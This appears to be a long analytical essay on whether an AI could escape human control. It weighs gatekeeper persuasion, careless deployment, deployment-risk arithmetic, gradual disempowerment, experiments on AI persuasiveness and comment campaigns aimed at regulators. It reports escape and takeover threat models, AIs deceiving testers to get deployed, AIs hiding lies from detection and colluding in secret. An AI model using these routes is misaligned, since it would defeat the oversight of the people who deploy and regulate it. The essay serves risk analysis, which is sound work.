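The easiest premise to grant is that the AI would have access to officials, since they already consult AI at work. The premise that it would want to get free is much less certain. Greater freedom would help with almost any aim, because it brings resources and the ability to act. But *AI 2027* acknowledges that researchers have reached no consensus about what goals early AGIs would have. In its story, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, and only the collective tries to preserve itself. The persuasive skill required depends on how much the gatekeeper stands to lose by agreeing.

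The weakest premise is that nobody effectively opposes the AI, at least when the argument is about governments. The rules of the box game guarantee this by forbidding the gatekeeper to consult anyone. A government hears from competitors, opposition parties, its own scientists and foreign states, and it usually has months to reconsider. It can also withdraw a permission, whereas the game ends as soon as the gatekeeper gives in. *AI 2027* has to explain how such opposition fails. Competing American companies ask for regulation too late, Congress fails to stop the project, and the safety team loses the vote. China's AI sees through Agent-5 but makes a secret deal with it, even though their aims differ.

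The assumption of a single dominant company already looks doubtful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of the year, and its scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Each rival would have a commercial reason to expose a dangerous competitor, and an AI of similar ability to help it do so.

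However, competition protects the rules only if someone gains from defending them. Companies that compete for customers may all want the same safety requirement removed, and their AIs could then give a regulator several seemingly independent arguments for the same exemption. Effective opposition would have to come from people with a different interest, such as a safety agency with its own experts or an insurer that pays for accidents. An operator working alone may hear from no such opponent, so an AI is much more likely to go unopposed there than in a legislature.

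## The view that careless deployment is the main way out

The argument about persuasion assumes that people will try to keep a dangerous AI contained. Yudkowsky himself doubts they will. He and Nate Soares answer "They won't" to the question "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Proponents of this view accept that containment could work. Developers could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, but then the AI would cure no diseases and invent nothing. Developers want AI to change the world, so containing it this way would defeat their purpose. In the short term, an assistant that can read email and browse the web also makes more money than one that can't. And if one company held back, a more reckless competitor would take its place.

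Sceptics used to tell Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies now train AI on computers with internet connections, let it run code, and give it more of their customers' data than people could ever monitor. Smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can find.

They also argue that a box would fail even if developers wanted one. Suppose an AI may talk only to Alice, who uses it to invent new technology. She has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, since no human could build the AI's inventions alone. Her job is to follow the AI's instructions, so it can act through her without having to persuade her.

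However, only the strictest box is "safe but useless." An AI that designs drug molecules can be useful without an internet connection, and a clinical trial can test the drug even if nobody knows how the AI found it. The commercial reasons also best explain why companies give access to products they believe are safe, and some companies do hesitate over models that worry their own staff. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, were asking whether they could safely release some models at all.

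### The boldest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to enter critical work slowly because hospitals and courts are cautious. The AI Futures Project replies that the two look only at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive users will determine the speed of adoption. Its examples include lawyers, who use chatbots so widely that some have cited cases the chatbot made up, and the many people who use AI at work against company policy.

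Its medical example is a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The figure comes from a 2024 survey by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. Only 107 doctors took part, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The survey excluded doctors who didn't already use general-purpose chatbots, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), so the 76% is a share of chatbot users, not of all doctors. The survey also found that 97% checked the answers in some way.

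Newer and larger surveys show that AI has spread quickly through medicine anyway. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. A survey by the doctors' network Doximity found that by November more than half of US doctors were using AI daily and few had clear rules for it (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026).

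Records of actual use also support this view. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of users' questions concerned clinical decisions, and users often asked about fields outside their own specialty. Electronic health records spread more slowly, and mainly after the government introduced regulation.

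The AI Futures Project's figure for government also needs correcting, because the 51% who used AI daily or several times a week were leaders and managers, according to the consulting firm EY, which ran the survey. The survey polled 445 senior officials in June 2024, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Government Agencies Embrace AI*. Among all public-sector staff, the polling firm Gallup put the share at 21% in March 2026, up from 10% in 2023, Smart Cities Dive reports. Agencies are slower to build AI into their own operations. In a 2026 EY survey of federal leaders, described by MeriTalk, only half had several AI projects fully in use, and 38% were still running pilots.

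These figures support the AI Futures Project's claim about how fast people start asking AI for advice. They don't show that institutions are giving AI control just as fast. A chatbot that suggests a dose to a doctor gains no access to the hospital's drug pumps by doing so. But a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field and follows the answer is in a position a little like Alice's.

The AI Futures Project concedes that even the hospital that adopts AI most aggressively is probably quite careful. Its argument depends more on AI companies, governments and armed forces. It thinks the companies will move fastest, because they face little regulation, know the technology well and already use their latest models in their own work.

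### Why people might deploy a dangerous system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy an AI that will later seek power in ways its designers never intended. He first gives reasons to expect caution. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly. A cleaning robot that killed cats would be hard to sell. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore worries less about systems that obviously misbehave than about useful ones that seem to behave well.

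In his model, the decision depends on how dangerous people believe the system is and on which gains and losses they take into account. In a simplified version, *p* is their estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous, *G* is what they gain if it is safe, and *L* is what they lose if it isn't. They deploy it when

(1 − p)G > pL

An AI's usefulness raises *G*. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees smarter than people and keeping them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees are willing to design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning election strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous. Politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it.

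That pressure is stronger when developers compete, because time spent on safety lets a rival get ahead. If one company accepts more risk to keep up, the others have a reason to do the same. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies compete hard without racing to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces stop them.

The owner of an AI system may also bear only part of the loss it causes. Suppose a system would earn its owner $1 billion if it is safe, but has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, of which the owner would pay $20 billion. With these invented figures, the owner's expected gain is $790 million, but counting all the damage gives an expected loss of about $1 billion. A law that made the owner pay for all the damage would make deployment look unprofitable to an owner who knew the true risk. An owner who believed the risk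 was only 0.1% would still expect to gain about $800 million and would go ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to make companies bear the cost of their accidents. That would give companies a reason to test more carefully, but the tests could still mislead them. According to Carlsmith, a system might behave well in testing because the tests never include the situations in which it would misbehave, or because it is trying to get deployed. The second problem doesn't arise with planes or nuclear plants, which don't try to look safer than they are.

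An AI that passes its tests by pretending is deceiving its gatekeepers, so that part of Carlsmith's account counts as persuasion. The rest doesn't require the AI to be skilled at deception. People could misjudge an AI that had never tried to influence them, or they could judge it correctly and still take the risk because most of the harm would fall on others.

### One lapse among a thousand deployers

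Carlsmith expects more and more organisations to be able to build such systems over time. Even if most are careful, some will be overconfident, or care more about profit than about harm to others. Suppose that 1,000 deployers each have an independent 0.5% chance of a serious lapse. The chance of at least one lapse is then about 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). To bring this below 5%, each deployer would have to make its own chance of a lapse about 100 times smaller.

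The result depends on how the risk is spread. In each case below, the average deployer has about a 0.5% chance of a lapse:

| How 1,000 deployers share the risk | Chance of at least one lapse | Average number of lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 0.5% chance | 99.3% | 5 |
| 990 have a 0.1% chance and 10 have a 40% chance, all independent | 99.8% | 5 |
| All rely on one shared safeguard, which has a 0.5% chance of failing | 0.5% | 5 |

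The example with ten reckless deployers is closest to the AI Futures Project's argument. Those ten alone create a 99.4% chance of a lapse. Stopping them would still leave a 63% chance of a lapse among the other 990. A shared safeguard rarely fails, but when it does, all 1,000 deployers have a lapse at once. This could happen if they all used the same model or the same supplier's default settings.

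Much more would have to happen before a lapse led to a catastrophe, however. The deployer may notice and withdraw the AI's access, or the AI may have no harmful aim. An AI that does seek power still needs money, computers and ways to avoid detection, while people and other AI systems work against it. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that shuts down its AI after noticing it trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. An AI that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to stop.

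If one serious lapse in 100 led to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in the first row of the table would be 4.9% instead of 99.3%. That is still alarming, and if the same risk applied every year, the chance over a decade would be 39%.

But people do learn from accidents. Carlsmith calls early failures in weaker systems "warning shots", which could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He thinks such corrections might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he doesn't rely on them. If developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect, and the warnings could then stop while the problem remained. AI might also improve too fast for laws and safety practices to keep up, and people can ignore a clear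 warning, as they have with climate change.

### Losing control without a lapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if AI never made a coordinated attempt to take power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to look after them.

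AI could weaken this dependence one decision at a time. A company might let an AI choose its suppliers because it chooses faster and better. Competitors that insist on human approval fall behind, so investors favour companies that automate. Fewer people train for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes those jobs harder to give back to people. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence policy, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might eventually struggle to afford basic necessities even while the economy seemed to thrive.

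On this view, all 1,000 deployers could avoid a lapse and still collectively give up control. Each decision might be reasonable, and each AI might do exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

The argument gives a clearer explanation of why people would delegate to AI than of why they could never take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace an AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that anyone who used these powers would lose ground to competitors who didn't. That is a serious obstacle for a single company, but a government can impose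 the same rule on every company in its country.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. But if mass unemployment caused a slump or a political revolt, investment in AI could collapse too.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people think society should deliberately hand certain decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, reported that this view had become common inside Anthropic. Some employees there believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping those decisions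 in human hands would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei argued for letting AI take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he thought society would need time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to resist handing over control longest in these cases. But Amodei also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

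Other executives had spoken out against such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Critics told Mills that giving up some decisions would gradually lead people towards losing their free will.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro reports him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that companies might need to slow or stop some deployments, for example when AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic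 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single car but harder to apply to a safety-critical system such as air traffic control, where an AI that completed every task from beginning to end would in practice be running the airspace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that enough delegated tasks can add up to control. Amodei's rivals face the same difficulty because they also sell AI that takes over people's work.

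A deliberate handover can be careful. A hospital might let an AI set drug doses after years of good results, with a plan to return the job to doctors if the results got worse. The plan would work only if the hospital still had doctors who could do the job. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned that AI would cause a loss of skills.

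## How persuasive AI is, and whether that would move an official

An AI would need to be good at persuasion to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, but not to get out through somebody's carelessness. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI is in experiments with tens of thousands of people. In most of these experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, discuss it with a chatbot by typing, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers compare them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They nearly always tell the AI what to argue, so the results show how persuasive it can be when directed, not whether it would argue for its own freedom.

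### How far a conversation shifts opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The typical version of the AI moved people's views by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

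Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, but much less to the leading commercial models. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop matched the older version of GPT-4o.

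Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a 27% increase. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

The fact-heavy approach made the AI less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The extra persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from lying, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A gatekeeper therefore can't assume an argument is true because it contains many factual claims.

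American voters choosing a president were harder to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) assigned people to chatbots that promoted one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, and reports even larger effects in Canada and Poland. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one voter in 25 switched to the chatbot's candidate in the United States, compared with one in ten in the other two countries.

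David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", although many participants still felt persuaded a month later. One likely reason is that people already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. An official who has worked on a rule for years may be similarly hard to persuade. Rand also warned, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out.

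Newer models also persuade people more than real campaign advertisements do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested 19,145 people across two experiments. A video advertisement raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition at state colleges by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with AI raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, against 5.9 for an advertisement, a figure estimated from an earlier study because a technical fault had left the new video blank. In the second experiment, which had no advertisements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8).

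Some of the AI's advantage over the videos may come from having more of the participant's time. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Chen and colleagues also tested only two issues and measured opinions immediately afterward. They found no general benefit from the instruction to use facts, which helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

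### AI against trained persuaders

A fairer test gives skilled people the same task as the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

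| Human persuader | Shift in participants' opinions (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost after coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

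Participants were bad at noticing when these claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05).

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

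AI's speed is an advantage only in live conversation, because people can spend weeks on a written submission to a regulator. But AI does well in writing too. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans short messages by professional political consultants or by GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. GPT-4's messages were two to three points more persuasive on average, although its clear advantage was limited to right-leaning positions.

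### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

A gatekeeper has to act to free an AI, so agreeing with it is not enough. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots argued for one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot argued for a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

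Persuasion had less effect when the request was more tedious. In the first experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation produced an average of 2.3 extra clicks.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18, which chance could easily explain. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

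These correlations compare methods rather than people. With only 15 combinations, a simple calculation puts the true correlation in the first experiment anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The results are strong evidence that AI can get people to take small actions, but weaker evidence that opinion and action are unconnected. Even so, we can't assume that the AI systems that change opinions most also change behaviour most.

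Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't already supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. If gatekeepers respond similarly, an AI would have more success getting a sympathetic official to act than converting a firm opponent.

AI can also persuade people to give money to charity. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

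A larger sum produced a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to an anti-malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, yet participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice.

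The researchers had asked the AI to advise, not to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show that people resist AI when more is at stake. When the model decided alone, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, and it affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An AI adviser might likewise agree with an official who already wanted to relax a rule, even if the AI had no aim of its own.

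### Getting a hearing outside the laboratory

All these experiments paid people to take part. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks this hides the hardest step. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting somebody's attention is difficult, and changing their view once you have it is harder still. The *Science* researchers largely agree. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports their caution that long, information-dense conversations may be the hardest thing to reproduce in real life.

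One study estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But traditional methods still reach large numbers of people more effectively, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

Simon's objection is strong for election campaigns and for an AI that contacts a regulator uninvited. It is much weaker for an operator who works with an AI all day, or an official who asks one to summarise the evidence on a proposed rule, because both have already given the AI their attention.

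People also dislike the idea of AI campaigners. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Respondents rated the contact nearly 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale if it came from a chatbot instead of a person, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. They were judging a description, which may not predict how they would react to a good argument.

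Knowing that a message comes from an AI may offer little protection. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same policy message with a label attributing it to an AI or a human expert, or with no label. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. But in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and a short warning that the chatbot was biased against them made it less persuasive.

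If officials react similarly, suspecting an AI's motives would protect them better than knowing it is a machine. They would have an obvious reason for suspicion if the AI asked for its own release, but may not if it recommended a small change to a reporting threshold.

### What carries over to a regulator

There is little direct evidence about officials. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the others. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Legislators replied to the AI's emails almost as often as to the students', with an overall difference of 2%.

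A reply suggests that an office thought a letter was worth answering, but it doesn't show that the legislator changed position. It seems nobody has yet tested whether an AI can change an official's decision.

Experiments with human lobbyists give some idea of how much harder that might be. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators technical information about real bills and budget items, but this did not increase the legislators' public support for the proposals in any of four experiments. In one of the experiments, a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information about bills to help veterans, which raised support by about four percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills.

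This evidence is limited. The staffer was assigned only 29 legislators. Three of the experiments measured support by counting tweets, and so few legislators tweeted that a modest effect would have been hard to detect. But the contrast between the staffer and the lobbyist suggests that an official's trust in the source can matter as much as the information. Camp and colleagues also cite a study in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their aides to dinner, but not by lobbying the aides at the capitol.

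An AI that writes to a regulator from outside is in the lobbyist's position, but it can't socialize with officials in person. It may also struggle to get a meeting. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman found that donating to campaigns made it easier to see influential people (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*). A company could buy such access on an AI's behalf, but the persuasion would then usually serve the company's aims. An AI that an agency's staff use for research already has access to them, and its position is closer to that of the trusted staffer.

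Expertise probably helps officials resist persuasion, though the experiments show only a modest benefit. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But these were ordinary people whose knowledge differed only somewhat. Someone who has inspected nuclear plants for 20 years may spot a false claim that these participants would miss, and has colleagues who can check other claims.

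Participants in these experiments heard only one side in each conversation, whereas officials also hear from opponents. The results therefore don't show how much of the AI's effect would remain after a competent reply. Participants also didn't risk their jobs or reputations by agreeing.

Making a rule is slow, because a regulator usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can examine. If persuasion faded in officials as it did in the expert experiments, only about 14% of the effect of a single conversation would remain after five to ten months. An AI that advised the same official every week might renew the effect each time, but researchers have not yet measured that. An agency can also act much faster, and with less scrutiny, by granting an exemption or choosing not to enforce a rule than by rewriting it.

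An operator who alone controls a network connection has fewer of these protections and, much like the people in the experiments, can act within minutes of a typed conversation.

### What is left of the prediction about self-interest

Researchers individually estimated how persuasive 275 people were in typed conversations about politics. None beat the AI's average, and the best fell four points short even after coaching. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasion now looks wrong, at least for this kind of conversation.

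Speed is arguably one of the minor advantages they allowed for, like patience, but its effect isn't small. The AI's effect on opinions was about 50% larger than the elite debaters', and there is no reason for an AI in ordinary use to type at human speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is safer than that view because it covers only persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a sacrifice, and the AI obtained more than three times as much extra money as the professional canvassers did. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often make small gifts willingly, and signing a petition for a cause you support is an even smaller sacrifice. No experiment has compared an AI with trained humans at persuading an engineer to risk dismissal or a regulator to risk a career, so the prediction could still be right in such cases.

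The prediction doesn't cover an official who already favours looser rules and has nothing to lose by relaxing them. The petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting sympathetic people to act. That official is therefore a more realistic target than the gatekeeper in the AI-box game, who is determined to refuse.

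## How AI and its makers influence rules today

Officials who already favour looser rules get help from AI and its makers. Companies hire AI-equipped firms to lobby these officials, government lawyers use AI to draft the changes, and people who own or run AI companies spend money to elect sympathetic politicians. To judge what we can learn about a contained AI from these cases, we need to know who wanted each change and whether AI altered the result.

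### Public comments on air-quality rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 to reject new rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have put a fee on gas models and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

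*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign, but people clearly directed it.

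It is much less clear that AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising letters, but its chief executive denies using them in this campaign, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* An adviser to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told her he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Some later accounts leave out this uncertainty. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "AI-generated comments". So does a state senator who wrote a bill partly in response to the case, in a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026).

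Nobody has established how many of the emails were genuine either. Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments, and only five replied. Two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may not be, because people whose names were misused have more reason to reply. But staff also noticed that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

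Unnamed insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", though in a sponsored magazine article. The agency's spokeswoman could not comment on whether they had any effect. The board also had other reasons to vote no. A federal court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and a US attorney had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink said the opponents included almost 40 local governments. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) adds that opponents, including the gas company, had wrongly described the rules as a ban.

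If one of the seven opponents had switched sides, the vote would have been a 6–6 tie, and two would have reversed it. In so close a contest, even a weak influence can decide the result. Suppose 12 members vote on whether to loosen a rule, and each independently backs the change with probability *p*. The chance that at least seven of them do is

P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 12. With invented values of *p*, this gives:

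| Chance that each member backs the change | Chance of at least seven votes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 38.7% |
| 60% | 66.5% |

Raising every member's chance of voting for a change from 40% to 50% more than doubles the chance of a majority. Raising it from 10% to 20% still leaves the change almost certain to fail. A campaign therefore gains most when a board is already nearly evenly split.

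Real members often make up their minds early. If five were certain to back the change, five to oppose it and two were undecided, the campaign would need both undecided members. Raising each one's chance of voting yes from 40% to 50% would raise the campaign's chance of success from 16% to 25%. This is a smaller gain, but the campaign would have to persuade only two people. The South Coast vote was close enough that the emails could have decided it, but so could the threat of a lawsuit.

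A similar campaign took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The Council received about $150,000 from the oil company Chevron in the quarter when it campaigned against the rule, but would not say what the money was for. The regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. The letters had asked for more study of the costs to homeowners, which is a reasonable request whoever wrote them. Staff might have recommended the delay even if only one economist had made the same argument.

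AI companies had a more direct interest in a case in New Mexico. Project Jupiter, a data centre for OpenAI and the software company Oracle, needs an air-quality permit for its gas-powered energy system. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 public comments on the application. About 60% contained the same letter in favour. About 4,700 others, mostly against, came from just 17 internet addresses. Several elected officials said someone had used their names without permission. Torrez stressed that he had not established who was responsible for any comment or what they intended.

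People can send a regulator thousands of copies of the same letter without AI. In 2017, before generative AI made plausible text almost free, the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026).

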